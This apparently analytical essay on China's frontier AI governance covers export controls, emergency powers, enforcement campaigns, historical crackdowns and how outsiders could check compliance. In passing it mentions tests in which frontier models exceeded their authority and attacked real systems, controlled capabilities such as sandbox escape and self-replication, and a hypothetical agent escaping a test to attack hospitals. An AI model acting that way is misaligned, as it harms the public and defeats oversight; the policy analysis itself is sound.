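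In April 2026 the state planner's office for foreign investment security reviews prohibited the purchase of Manus and told the parties to undo it. Manus announced in August that it had ended the arrangement and was independent again. The review took about four months to reach a decision, and the decision took another four to take full effect, even though the company had already left China.

This is strong evidence of state power over an AI firm but weak evidence of a safety policy, because officials intervened over who would own the technology, and nobody had shown that the agent was dangerous. Nanfengchuang reports that Fudan University's development institute had criticised the company for "bathing", meaning washing off its Chinese identity, before it went abroad. An investment review also requires an investment, so the same office could not have used one to stop Manus from releasing a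 hazardous agent for free.

### What Announcement 48 would control

The export rules that MOFCOM and the science ministry proposed on 16 October 2026, in Announcement 48, come much closer to a frontier safeguard. They would amend a catalogue of technologies whose export is either prohibited or restricted, meaning that exporters need official permission, as CSET explains in its translation of the 2025 edition. The ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) counts six AI prohibitions and seventeen restrictions.

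The prohibition most relevant to catastrophic risk covers AI with strong offensive cyber abilities. Akin describes this as technology that generates malicious code, adapts to get past defences and keeps changing its form to avoid detection, if it meets set thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Colville also lists escaping sandboxes and self-replication. "Self-replication" could mean malicious code that spreads, as computer worms have done for decades, or an AI model that copies itself to another machine, and the difference matters a great deal. The first meaning seems more likely because the entry is about cyberattacks, although an AI agent could do both.

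Other prohibitions concern models trained on "core data", the most sensitive legal category of data, and high-performance agents built for sensitive government or military uses. No AI entry in Akin's summary mentions biology, which is odd because the same announcement would prohibit exporting techniques for making pathogens more dangerous by genetic modification or repeated passage through hosts. A model that taught someone these techniques would be controlled only if it qualified for another reason, such as its size.

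The restricted list covers advanced agents, AI that finds software vulnerabilities, and the core technology of models that exceed thresholds for computing power, parameters or global ranking. Core technology includes weights, source code, architecture and important checkpoints. An agent could qualify if, for example, it breaks a job into at least 20 steps with high accuracy or reliably chooses among 200 outside tools.

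These prohibitions and licences were still proposals when the comment period closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described them as proposals on 3 December. A final version could easily take most of a year. In an earlier revision, MOFCOM's consultation notice gave the public until 28 January 2023 to comment, and the final announcement followed on 21 December that year.

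One part of Announcement 48 is already in force. Since 16 October, anyone exporting a listed technology has had to register first, even if the export was already under way (商务部, 2026). Registration is required when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control, and MOFCOM can add other cases by notice. The exporter has to name the recipient, destination, use and expected value. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision in which the ministry required registration while still collecting comments.

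Through registration, MOFCOM learns who is about to send what abroad, but exporters do not need its approval. The system also relies on exporters to classify their technology honestly. In answers that the technology site IT Home (2026) reprinted, MOFCOM told reporters that exporters must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. Even an honest developer could conclude that it has nothing to register if it has never measured its model's hacking ability.

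### Automatic licences and open weights

The rules' treatment of open-weight releases matters most for safety. Technology that is already public would be exempt. A new release of restricted technology would qualify for an "automatic licence", which MOFCOM says would allow export almost as soon as the company reports it.

Nobody outside the ministry knows how automatic the licensing would be. Colville points out that China has no established procedure for automatically licensing technology exports. It has used automatic licences for imports of goods since 2004, and these usually take ten working days. He thinks the ministries mainly want to monitor releases and will let most through, but notes that they could later use the licences to delay or block them.

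The scope is also uncertain. Four days after the announcement, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, a system that makes models run more efficiently. Colville argues that DeepInfer, though not a model, might count as core technology because the draft covers methods for speeding up inference and DeepInfer supports one of the most-used models in the world.

Even a licence that MOFCOM always grants would put an official step between a finished model and its first public download. Chinese rules have so far had no such step. The ministries could then add a condition, such as a result from an approved test of the model's hacking ability. The licence requirement would also affect releases inside China, because a company can't realistically publish weights for everyone in China and keep them from everyone else. As proposed, though, the licence seems to involve no safety examination.

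The cyber prohibition would be stricter, since Akin describes automatic licences only for restricted technologies. Publishing a model that met the prohibition's thresholds would presumably be an illegal export, although the public-domain exemption makes this less clear. If MOFCOM confirmed that reading, China would have something close to a binding ban on releasing the weights of certain dangerous models, though someone would still have to test whether a model met the thresholds.

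### What stays outside the export rules

Announcement 48 applies to technology that moves from China to another country. A developer could still train a model covered by the cyber prohibition, use it internally and offer it to Chinese customers, subject to the ordinary rules on public services. The announcement would not apply to a Chinese criminal who rented that model from a Chinese cloud company, because the criminal would not be exporting anything.

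Many foreign users would also keep their access. MOFCOM said that the controls on restricted models would not cover use through apps, websites or APIs, or lightweight versions that run on a user's own device. Installing a full restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, but the Chinese company could get an automatic licence if it owned the servers.

This distinction makes some sense for safety, because a developer can police a model's users only while it keeps the weights private. But Announcement 48 does not require developers to police users.

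### Safety or technology protection

MOFCOM gave safety as a reason for the AI controls. Its spokesperson warned that the listed cyber technology could be used to attack critical infrastructure and might reach non-state or malicious actors, and said the controls would help keep AI under human control. Xi and the CAC had described frontier risk in very similar terms earlier in the year. The ban on exporting methods for enhancing pathogens also makes more sense as a safety measure than as a way to protect an industry.

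Chinese commentary gives at least as much weight to protecting technology. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), analysts spoke of preventing the outflow of core technologies. A column in HK01 compared the listed technologies to family assets and saw them as leverage against American chip controls. There is a precedent for that use. According to The Straits Times, Beijing added algorithms to the export-control catalogue in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business.

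The frontier-model entry mostly supports the protective reading. A model can qualify by ranking in the global top ten, and ChinaTalk notes that the rankings may concern training efficiency or how often people use the model. These indicate a model's commercial value but are poor measures of its danger. MOFCOM also promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they were no longer advanced. A model that can help design a weapon is still dangerous after a better one appears, though controlling it would achieve less if foreigners could download an equivalent elsewhere.

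The two motives may be hard to separate in Beijing. ChinaTalk quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi called protecting intellectual property a matter of national security. Most plausibly, the cyber prohibition is largely about safety and the frontier-model licence is largely about keeping valuable technology under Chinese control. The motive matters most for enforcement when the two conflict. A ministry that wants to protect Chinese technology has little reason to refuse a model that is dangerous but no longer valuable, or to restrict a valuable one that stays in China.

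### Powers for an emergency

If a model were already causing harm, officials would not have to wait for these procedures. The Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, lets governments close premises, restrict the use of equipment and stop business activities that could make an emergency worse. If an agent escaped from a test and began attacking hospitals from a data centre in Guizhou, local officials could order the operator to shut down the servers within hours, before settling who was responsible.

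The law was written for natural disasters, accidents, epidemics and threats to public security, so officials would have to fit an AI incident into one of those categories. That would probably not delay them much. TC260 has also published an emergency response guide for generative AI services, which sorts incidents by type and severity and sets out how providers should prepare for them, respond to them and review them afterward. The guide is voluntary, and it mainly covers services with a provider who can be found and can switch them off.

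Emergency powers are therefore well suited to a system running on known machines in China. They are much less useful against a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and they give officials no regular way to inspect models before something goes wrong.

### What a campaign could add

The first argument for a campaign is that power is divided between agencies. MOFCOM may soon be able to refuse an export. The CAC registers chatbots but has no clear power over a developer that only publishes weights. The industry ministry licenses telecom and cloud businesses, and the police can investigate someone who uses a model to commit a crime. A joint campaign could give all of them the same target and deadline.

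Several ministries dealt with the Manus case together without a campaign. The leadership can convene agencies whenever it cares enough. A campaign seems more necessary when the agencies have to act on many organisations, not just the developers. Cloud companies rent out the computers on which other people run open-weight models, hosting sites such as Alibaba's ModelScope distribute copies, and smaller firms retrain the models and sell the results under new names.

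If testers found that a widely used Chinese model gave serious help with cyberattacks, summoning its developer would not affect most of this network. Local offices could help without knowing how to evaluate models. They would need a list of the dangerous versions and instructions to make hosts remove them, cloud companies stop offering them and app developers replace them. This resembles the takedowns that the CAC already organises, although renamed copies would be harder to find than banned videos.

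Through a campaign, Beijing would also tell officials outside the CAC that the problem had become a priority. A city government that has invested in a developer would normally want the developer's next model released on time. It might accept a delay more readily if Beijing had publicly ordered one and would judge the city on the result. Beijing would not send the city that message by pressing the developer privately.

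Officials would probably do best to use a summons or a delayed filing for one known model, emergency powers for an incident in progress, and an export licence for weights about to leave the country. A campaign suits cleaning up copies and services across many firms. Regular testing of every new frontier model needs a permanent rule, because none of these tools provides it.

### A campaign as a bridge to licensing

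China has used a campaign to prepare for a permanent rule before. In August 2009 police began a two-month national campaign against drunk driving. They already had breath tests and a legal limit, and the campaign showed that they could enforce the limit widely. In 2011 legislators made drunk driving a crime, even when it caused no accident. Other factors, including several notorious crashes, also contributed to the change, but the campaign gave legislators a working practice to put into law.

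Frontier AI still has no equivalent of the breath test, but some Chinese specialists want to build one. In a commentary that Xinhua published on 28 October 2026, Hu Naying, who helps run safety governance work at CAICT's AI institute, called for stronger independent testing of highly autonomous models before release. She also wanted models retested after major updates or whenever they gained new tools or permissions, and a cycle in which developers fix faults and testers check again. She reported that CAICT had reproduced cases in which frontier models exceeded their authority and attacked real systems under certain test conditions.

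Her proposal fits how China already tends to regulate. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* observes that Beijing relies on duties for developers, standards, security assessments and outside tests, and has not proposed the independent monitors inside AI companies that Anthropic has advocated. A campaign could make the outside tests mandatory. For a few months, the CAC could have every frontier developer hold back new weights until a team had tested them, while MOFCOM used its registration data to look for transfers that the developers had not mentioned.

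The results could then go into two permanent procedures. The CAC could require a dangerous-capability test in the filing for public services, and MOFCOM could make the same test a condition of the automatic licence for open weights. Together they would cover most of the ways a Chinese model reaches other people. Neither procedure would cover a model that a company used only internally, so the ministries would need a new rule for such models.

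This plan would work only if officials wrote the permanent rules while the campaign was running. Otherwise developers could wait for the inspectors to leave and then release the models they had held back. If MOFCOM takes as long over its new catalogue as it did in 2023, the export licence would not exist until about October 2027. A campaign that began at the end of 2026 would have to last about ten months to continue until then, more than twice as long as the CAC's 2026 campaign on AI abuses.

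## How long a campaign could hold against industrial policy

A campaign on frontier models would face opposition from inside the government, which also wants AI used throughout the economy by 2027. A campaign "holds" if officials keep up the pressure on firms even as they have to give up more to do so. It may therefore be holding well even if it misses its deadline. If a campaign reaches its goal in a few weeks and officials give up little, its success is weak evidence that they would have kept up the pressure had they needed to give up more.

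### What industrial policy wants from AI

China's main plan for spreading AI, AI Plus, is set out in the State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025). It calls for the penetration rate of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The State Council put the state planner in charge of coordination and told every province and ministry to carry out the plan. The plan also has clauses on security and on improving the filing system, but neither sets a numerical target.

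Some local governments have promised more than Beijing asked for. Chongqing's action plan of December 2025 aims to pass 70% by 2026, a year before Beijing's deadline, and 80% by 2027. The city's five-year AI plan, from July 2026, also sets a target for its core AI industry of more than 250 billion yuan (about $35 billion) by 2030. A national policy translated by CSET calls for 1,000 high-level industrial agents and 500 typical applications in manufacturing alone.

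Most AI results that officials can easily count are industrial. A mayor can report how many factories use AI agents, but has no comparable figure for dangerous models that nobody released.

Still, the adoption targets conflict with frontier safeguards less than they seem to. A factory can meet its target with last year's model, so holding back a few new models would hardly affect the 70% figure. But requiring a safety test for every agent would affect it a great deal.

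The conflict with open-source policy is more direct. The State Council wants Chinese open-source projects with international influence, and encourages universities to give students credit for contributing to them. Xi repeated the commitment to open source in his July 2026 speech. Kendra Schaefer writes in DigiChina's collection of comments that part of the appeal is that free Chinese models could make other countries dependent on Chinese technology while cheap, open American alternatives are lacking. Kristy Loke, a contributor to the report by Graylin and colleagues, thinks Beijing has little incentive to ban open models altogether, but she expects it to prohibit clear misuse and "unchecked capabilities", which leaves room for a narrow ban.

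Rivalry with the United States makes any delay look worse. In August 2026 Zhipu claimed that GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a major cybersecurity benchmark. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) also mentions a Reuters report that the White House was drafting plans to make other countries choose between the American and Chinese AI camps. An official who held GLM-5.3 back for its hacking ability would have restricted the skill that Zhipu was advertising as proof that China had caught up.

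Local leaders have their own reasons to want releases on time. According to Graylin, their superiors judge them on jobs, growth in business and the tax base, innovation, and social stability. Of these, only stability gives them a reason to restrain a developer, and a model that could help someone make a pathogen causes no unrest until someone misuses it. City governments also give AI firms offices, some computing power and access to senior officials. Many want shares in return, which would also give the cities a financial interest in the firms.

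### How the pressure weakens

If the CAC told every frontier developer to hold back new model weights until a team had tested them, the pressure to comply could weaken in four ways, which would probably overlap.

Leaders' attention shifts first, for example to a trade dispute or a flood. The notice still applies, but deputies start attending meetings in their place, and ministries take back the specialists they lent. Developers would notice quickly, because inspectors would ask for fewer logs and stop following up on late answers.

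Agencies that promote industry then ask for exemptions, which they can do without opposing the campaign. The industry ministry could suggest that models for manufacturing should skip the queue, or that a minor update does not count as a new model. Something similar may have happened to the generative AI measures. The CAC's draft of April 2023 would have made providers guarantee the accuracy of their training data and given them three months to retrain a model that had produced prohibited content. By July, six other agencies had joined the CAC as authors, including the state planner and the science and industry ministries. The final text replaced the guarantee with a call for efforts to improve accuracy, dropped the three-month deadline and exempted models that the public could not use. Companies had also commented on the draft, so the ministries may not have been solely responsible for the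 changes.

Local governments can protect firms without openly refusing an order, most easily by accepting whatever the firms report. Asian Legal Business describes this happening with online lenders after the banking regulator passed their supervision to local authorities. City finance bureaus handed the task to district bureaus, which relied on data from the lenders and, according to one person involved, had no time to analyse it. Those officials may have been overworked rather than protective, but the lenders benefited either way. A district office would depend even more on a frontier developer's data, since it could not repeat the developer's tests.

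Finally, if growth slows or a foreign competitor pulls ahead, leaders may tell officials to avoid excesses. Officials who had feared punishment for being too lenient then have to worry about being too strict. Leaders can call the change a correction, so a campaign may effectively end without anyone cancelling it.

### The lending campaign

China's campaign against peer-to-peer lending lasted far longer than its organisers planned. The lending platforms were websites that matched savers with borrowers. *Wait-and-See or Whack-a-Mole*, by Xu, Taylor and Ren, describes how regulators at first welcomed such internet finance as an innovation and mostly left it alone, which allowed fraud to spread. Many platforms turned out to be Ponzi schemes that paid early investors with money from later ones.

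The authorities began a clean-up of internet finance in April 2016 and planned to finish by March 2017. They extended it to June 2018, and then by another one to two years, according to *China’s Prolonged War Against Internet Financial Risks* (2018), a report in the Chinese business magazine Caixin. The second extension is the best evidence that the campaign held. Sixty-three platforms got into financial distress or came under investigation in June 2018, more than in any month of the previous year, and 23 more followed in the first ten days of July. Regulators responded by planning special inspections and heavier punishments, and by making officials accountable if they failed to control the risks.

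| Date | Platforms operating | Loans outstanding |
|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | over 3,600 | no figure |
| June 2016 | no figure | 540 billion yuan |
| June 2018 | 1,842 | 1.3 trillion yuan |
| October 2019 | 427 | 590 billion yuan |
| June 2020 | 29 | no figure |
| Mid-November 2020 | 0 | no figure |

The figures for October 2019 come from Caixin's *Is China's Once-Booming P2P Sector Facing a Dead End* (2019), and China Banking News (2020) tracked the last platforms' closures. Estimates of the peak number of platforms differ, and the banking regulator later put it at about 5,000, according to Xinhua's *China's P2P platform number falls to zero* (2020).

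In the first two years of the crackdown on peer-to-peer lending, the number of platforms fell while lending more than doubled. A regulator who published only the number of closures could have claimed success while the amount of money at risk was growing. The regulator said lending then shrank for 28 months in a row. Caixin's *China's 4-Year Crackdown Leaves Just Three P2P Lenders Standing* (2020) reported that investors were still owed more than 800 billion yuan ($115 billion) in August 2020.

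The campaign against P2P lending held, but it was not a good model of regulation. *The Fall of Online P2P Lending in China* (Huang and Wang, 2021) blames the industry's disappearance on "regulatory dysfunction", in which the central government reacted too late and then too harshly, while local regulators failed to balance growth against protecting investors. An equally blunt campaign on AI might eliminate all of China's open-weight developers, including the careful ones.

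### The energy drive of 2021

The energy-saving drive of 2021 gave way much sooner. That year China aimed to cut energy use per unit of output by 3%, and each province had its own target, according to *Weekly Review 40/2021* from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute. Provinces also had caps on total energy use. Many fell behind in the first half of the year.

On 30 July the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group, called on officials to "rectify campaign-style carbon reduction", as translated in Carbon Brief's *China issues new ‘single-game’ instructions to guide its climate action*. The aim was to cushion businesses, supply chains and prices, according to Caixin's *Chinese Leaders Call to Curb Over-Aggressive Moves to Cut Emissions* (2021). But Carbon Brief's *China Briefing, 19 August 2021* (2021) explains that the state planner counted going easy on energy-hungry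 projects as "campaign-style", as well as setting unrealistic targets.

The planner then increased pressure on the provinces. On 17 August it gave ten of them red alerts for missing targets, and on 16 September it tightened approval of large energy users, according to S&P Global. By late September, 16 of the 31 provincial-level governments were rationing electricity, Power Magazine (2021) reported, citing the South China Morning Post. Textile and steel factories shut down, and some households lost power, according to Caixin's *How China Stumbled Into a Giant Energy Shortage* (2021).

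The energy targets caused only part of this. Carbon Brief's *China Briefing, 30 September 2021* (2021) cites Chinese reporting that Jiangsu, Yunnan and Zhejiang rationed power because they were enforcing the targets too strictly, while Guangdong, Hunan and Anhui were short of electricity. In the north-east, coal was scarce and expensive, and the wind had dropped. Dialogue Earth notes that some observers dismissed the emphasis on environmental rules as "industrial spin". Yuan Jiahai, an energy economist quoted in Carbon Brief's *How power shortages might accelerate China’s climate action*, blamed a coal shortage.

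The dispute matters for AI because a campaign can lose support over economic damage it did not cause. If a big developer lost customers during a testing drive, its allies could blame the inspectors even if the customers left because rivals had better products.

Rationing began to ease in late October, about ten weeks after the red alerts, as mines produced more coal, according to China Daily (2021). In December the leadership exempted new renewable energy, and energy used as a raw material, from the caps on total consumption. In March 2022 the government set no annual target for energy intensity and said it would judge progress over the whole five-year plan. Its measures after the shortages still included curbs on new high-emission projects.

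### The crackdown on internet companies

The crackdown on internet platform companies lasted longer than the energy drive but also eased under economic pressure. It began in November 2020, when regulators stopped Ant Group's share offering, and in April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion). In *High Wire* (2024), the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that Chinese technology regulation tends to follow a cycle. Leaders tolerate fast growth for years and then turn against it. Agencies eager to show loyalty overshoot, partly because bad news reaches top leaders slowly, and leaders relax once the damage threatens growth or stability. The timing fits her account. In April 2022, while Shanghai was under Covid-19 lockdown, the Politburo promised to finish the rectification of platforms and return to normal supervision. The economy was only 0.4% larger that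 quarter than a year earlier. The lockdowns probably did more damage than the crackdown, but they made leaders less willing to put more pressure on large private employers.

### Why the lending campaign lasted

The lending and energy campaigns differed most clearly in who seemed to be causing the harm. Lending platforms had lost people's savings and victims protested in the streets, so closing a platform became safer than protecting it for local officials judged on stability. More pressure on lenders looked like a response to the harm. In the energy drive, the pressure itself looked like the cause, because the public could see factories and homes losing power, while the benefit of lower emissions was distant.

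Substitutes also mattered. Peer-to-peer borrowers could try a bank or one of the large payment companies, but a steel mill had no alternative to electricity. By 2018, few powerful agencies still wanted peer-to-peer lending to grow, while every ministry wanted reliable power.

But the state can withdraw its support. Regulators had once welcomed these lenders as innovators, and the state could turn against open-weight developers too if their models caused enough damage inside China.

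Three cases are too few to show which difference mattered most. The lending campaign may also have been easier to sustain than it looks, because tight credit and frightened investors were already forcing platforms to close. Investors are unlikely to abandon a successful AI developer in the same way.

In ordinary times, frontier AI resembles energy and the internet companies more than lending. Many agencies want it, its customers have done nothing wrong, and the harm a safeguard prevents is invisible. A serious attack on Chinese hospitals using a Chinese model could make frontier AI more like lending, by making local leaders see the developer as a threat to stability.

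A narrow campaign might last longer in AI than in energy because holding back a new model does not switch off the old ones. Factories and hospitals could keep working with the models they have. The campaign would mostly hurt the developer and China's position in the race with American firms. Most of the groups whose complaints get the Politburo's attention, such as households that lose heating when energy is restricted, would have nothing to complain about.

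### Which safeguards would cost industry most

How long a campaign could hold therefore depends heavily on what it requires. The ranking below runs from the cheapest safeguard to the most expensive. It is conjecture and assumes that no recent disaster has changed leaders' priorities.

| Safeguard | Main cost | Who would object most | Chance of holding for four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | About a month's delay, staff and computing power | Small developers that release often | Good |
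| Ban on releasing the weights of certain models | Less foreign influence, fewer free models to build on | Promoters of open source, firms that adapt the models | Fair if it covers few models |
| Ban on offering those models at all | Lost customers and revenue | Developers and their home cities | Poor |
| Pause in training | Lost ground to American rivals, idle chips | Nearly everyone in industrial policy | Very poor |

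If testers need 30 days for each model, a testing duty would make developers release every model a month later than they otherwise would. The delay would not accumulate, because a developer can train the next model while testers examine the finished one. A constant lag of a month is noticeable when Chinese models are about six months behind the American frontier, but it is not ruinous. Limited computing power is a harder problem. Several people told Graylin that American chip restrictions leave Chinese laboratories with less capacity for testing, so a thorough test would compete with work that earns money.

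A ban on releasing certain weights might hurt developers less than it hurts the state. Graylin found that ordinary chatbots and text services earn little inside China and that a growing share of developers' revenue comes from abroad. A developer that keeps its weights private can still sell access to customers abroad, and no other company can offer the same model for less. Schaefer expects the rising cost of training to make closed models more attractive even without a ban. The ban would mainly hurt firms that build on free models and officials who want the rest of the world to depend on Chinese ones.

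This changes if the ban also stops the developer from selling access. The developer would then have paid for a model that earns nothing, and its home city would see fewer jobs and less tax revenue. DeepSeek might survive this better than most developers, since Graylin reports that it is now partly state-owned and expects the state to underwrite its success.

A training pause would be the hardest to sustain. If American developers kept working at the same pace, a four-month pause would widen a six-month gap to about ten months. Chinese developers would keep paying for rented chips they could not use for training, and some of their best researchers might leave. Every new American release would strengthen the argument for an exemption. A pause that American developers also observed would avoid much of this, though each government would then worry that the other side was training in secret.

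This ranking would change with each rule's scope and deadlines. A ban on publishing the weights of any new frontier model could cost more than a two-week pause, and a testing requirement that set no deadline for the testers could in practice become a ban on releases.

### Two releases in one campaign

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August. At that pace, one developer would bring out about two models during a four-month campaign. Both of Zhipu's models and Moonshot's Kimi K3 appeared during the CAC's 2026 campaign on AI abuses, which gave the companies no reason to wait.

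If the CAC had tested Kimi K3 before publishing its report on 2 September, the test would not have covered Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot announced about seven weeks later. Moonshot had weakened K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, but another developer might strengthen its model's hacking ability in a new version.

Short intervals between releases also make a freeze harder to sustain. A developer with nothing ready to release loses little in the first month. By the fourth, it may have two finished models waiting while foreign competitors have released theirs. Developers would therefore push hardest for exemptions just when leaders had started to lose interest.

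Regulators could limit the backlog by examining small updates quickly and saving full tests for models with clearly greater abilities. They would still have to decide which updates were small, and a developer could split a large improvement across several small updates. Unless a permanent procedure such as licensing replaced the campaign, the CAC would have to repeat the same argument with each company every two months.

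### Security as a condition of development

Beijing would deny that safeguards conflict with industrial policy. The State Council's AI Plus plan calls for monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. Mint quotes Lu Wei, vice-chairman of an industry association that the CAC supervises, as saying that high-level security "does not constrain innovation—it safeguards innovation". Safeguards can indeed help the industry. A company that knows the limits from the start is less likely to build its business around a practice that regulators later forbid, and a disaster caused by a Chinese model could set the whole industry back.

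Recent experience also supports the argument. Since 2022, China has added rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, chatbots and content labeling, and its developers have kept catching up. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, cited by Mint, counted 35 notable Chinese models in 2025 against 59 American ones and judged that the performance gap had "effectively closed". Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argues that China shows a country can regulate AI without losing the race.

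That is good evidence that China can sustain rules that are easy for developers to follow. It is much weaker evidence that China could sustain demanding ones, because a developer can usually comply with the existing rules by filtering a chatbot's answers. None of these rules has made a company keep a finished model off the market because it was too capable. The officials who describe security as a safeguard for innovation have not yet had to choose between the two on a model that China badly wanted to release.

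Sheehan notes that the existing rules' testing requirements also delayed some launches at first and drove some companies away from generative AI. The firms that stayed learned what the CAC would accept and began to plan for the delays. If tests for dangerous capabilities followed the same course, the worst disruption would come in the first few months, when a campaign's pressure is strongest. Large companies such as Alibaba and Tencent could probably absorb it. Zhipu and Moonshot have less money to spare, and they are among the developers whose open models most need testing.

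## What outside observers could infer about compliance

If Beijing ran a four-month campaign on frontier safeguards, foreign governments, researchers and rival developers would want to know whether it had worked. Most would have to judge from outside, because the CAC publishes totals more readily than case files and Chinese companies rarely discuss their dealings with regulators.

An observer might want to establish that the authorities announced a campaign, that officials acted on it, that firms changed their conduct, or that the risk of a catastrophe fell. Each is harder to show than the one before, and none guarantees the next. For example, officials could summon every frontier developer without changing how any of them tests its models. Even if all the developers started testing, the risk could still rise if their models improved faster than their safeguards.

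| Evidence | What it mainly bears on | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign notice | Announcement | Very little, but a secret order produces no notice |
| Official tallies | Official action | More violations to find, broader definitions, pressure to report big numbers |
| Named penalties | Official action; conduct of the firm named | A regulator's choice of an easy example |
| Filing lists | Official action on public services | A rush of new products, slow paperwork |
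| Release dates | Firms' conduct | Failed training runs, chip shortages, marketing |
| Published safety reports | Firms' conduct | Disclosure of tests that firms already ran |
| Tests of released models | Firms' conduct and, in part, risk | General technical progress, training for the test |
| Data on computing facilities | Firms' conduct, if the rule limits training | Idle chips, work moved abroad |

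### What filing lists and safety reports can show

The CAC's tallies from 2025 and 2026 are good evidence that officials acted, but of little else. Filing lists are slightly more useful because they date the regulator's approvals. According to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*, the state usually takes two to three months to review a deployment, and deployments surged about three months after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. If the CAC started to require a dangerous-capability test, reviews might take five months. Outsiders could notice the delay if they knew when companies had finished their models, but they seldom do. The lists also leave out applications that the CAC has stalled and developers that publish weights without running a service.

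Published safety reports offer a better baseline. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 Chinese model releases by nine developers from 2021 to 15 September 2026. It looked for specific results on a named model, such as its resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions), and did not count general claims that a company had tested. It found results for 31 releases, or 3.6%, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Nine releases had results by launch and sixteen got them afterwards, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349, as Antipov reports.

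If the CAC ordered developers to publish test results before release, the share of releases with results at launch should rise from about 1% to nearly 100%, and anyone could check this without Chinese help. If it required testing but not publication, the share might not change. SemiAnalysis acknowledged that companies may have tested privately, so some of the 813 releases without any disclosure may have been tested. It also gave no comparable figures for American developers.

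An observer would have to read the reports as well as count them. Only four of the nine documents available at launch covered the model's behavior, and only three documents included tests of abilities relevant to cyberattacks or biology. SemiAnalysis found no frontier text model from a major Chinese developer with published tests across cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. A campaign could therefore greatly increase the number of reports without producing one that properly addressed catastrophic risk.

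Safety ratings have a similar weakness. For the Future of Life Institute's 2026 comparison, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, relying largely on public documents and a survey. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not answer the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A low grade could mean that a company has poor safeguards or that it says little about them. If a campaign led companies to disclose more, their grades would probably improve even if their models were no safer.

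### The Bitcoin-mining ban

China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining is unusually well measured for a Chinese crackdown. Miners run computers that compete to add blocks of transactions to Bitcoin's public ledger. Anyone can estimate their combined computing power, called the hashrate, from how quickly they find blocks, but locating the miners is harder. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated each country's share of the hashrate from a sample of mining pools, in which miners combine their power and share the rewards. Four pools (BTC.com, Poolin, ViaBTC and Foundry) gave it aggregated data on where their members connected from.

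| Date | China's recorded share of world hashrate |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% |
| April 2021 | 46% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22.3% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% |

The fall to zero looked convincing at first because the global hashrate dropped by 38% in June, roughly China's share just before the crackdown (Rauchs 2021, *Geographic shift*). This suggested that Chinese miners had all stopped at about the same time. But Rauchs wrote only that *declared* operations had fallen to zero, and he suspected that some miners elsewhere were disguising their location.

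China reappeared in the data in September, at 30.47 exahashes per second, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). (An exahash is a billion billion guesses at the code that completes a block.) The centre doubted that anyone could have found or built that much hidden capacity in a month. It thought it more likely that many Chinese miners had operated covertly in July and August, using foreign proxy servers or virtual private networks to appear to be elsewhere. By September they seem to have felt safe enough to use local proxies, which are faster and therefore slightly more profitable.

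The centre's own numbers support this explanation. They imply a world total of about 121 exahashes per second in August and 137 in September. If China really went from zero to 30 in that month, the rest of the world must have fallen from 121 to about 106, even though mining was booming in the United States and Kazakhstan. At least half of China's new capacity had probably been counted as foreign before. Germany and Ireland, where the centre knew of no significant mining, fell from 9% of the recorded hashrate in August to 5% by January.

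The ban still had a real effect, since miners can't fake a 38% fall in the world total by using a proxy to hide where they are. A large part of the Chinese industry switched off, and some of it moved abroad. But the ban didn't cause all of the long decline, because China's share had already fallen from 75.5% to 46% before it, according to Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance data. The later shares also need careful reading. China's share slipped between September and January, but China's recorded capacity rose from 30 to about 40 exahashes per second because the world total was growing so fast.

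An observer in August 2021 could correctly have concluded that Beijing had announced a ban, that officials had enforced it and that most miners had changed their conduct, but not that mining in China had ended. It is less clear whether the ban reduced the harm from mining. The centre cites research suggesting that it made Bitcoin's environmental footprint worse, partly because miners lost access to Chinese hydropower. If so, an observer would have been wrong to infer from the closed mines that emissions had fallen. This doesn't make the ban a failure, because Beijing also had financial reasons for it.

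### Why AI training is harder to observe

Frontier AI has no equivalent of the hashrate. Miners have to broadcast a block to get paid for it, but a developer can finish a training run and tell nobody. If Chinese developers stopped training for four months, no public total would show their share disappearing.

Satellite images can show a data centre's size and cooling equipment, and electricity data may indicate how heavily it is being used. But a company can use the same chips to train a model, run one for customers or conduct experiments. If it paused training and rented the chips to a video app, the data centre might look much the same in satellite images.

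Much of the relevant hardware is also outside China, partly because Huawei's AI chips are about two generations behind the leading foreign ones, as practitioners told Graylin and colleagues. Counting chips in Chinese data centres would therefore miss much of the activity. A Chinese order to pause could also push more training abroad, much as the ban on cryptocurrency mining pushed miners to Kazakhstan.

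Most of the safeguards Beijing might enforce would barely change how much computing power developers use. Testing a model takes far less computing power than training it, so from outside, a developer that tests thoroughly looks almost the same as one that skips the test. A developer that withholds a dangerous model's weights has already used the electricity to train it. Computing data would be most useful for checking a training pause, the safeguard China is least likely to sustain.

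### Tests of released models

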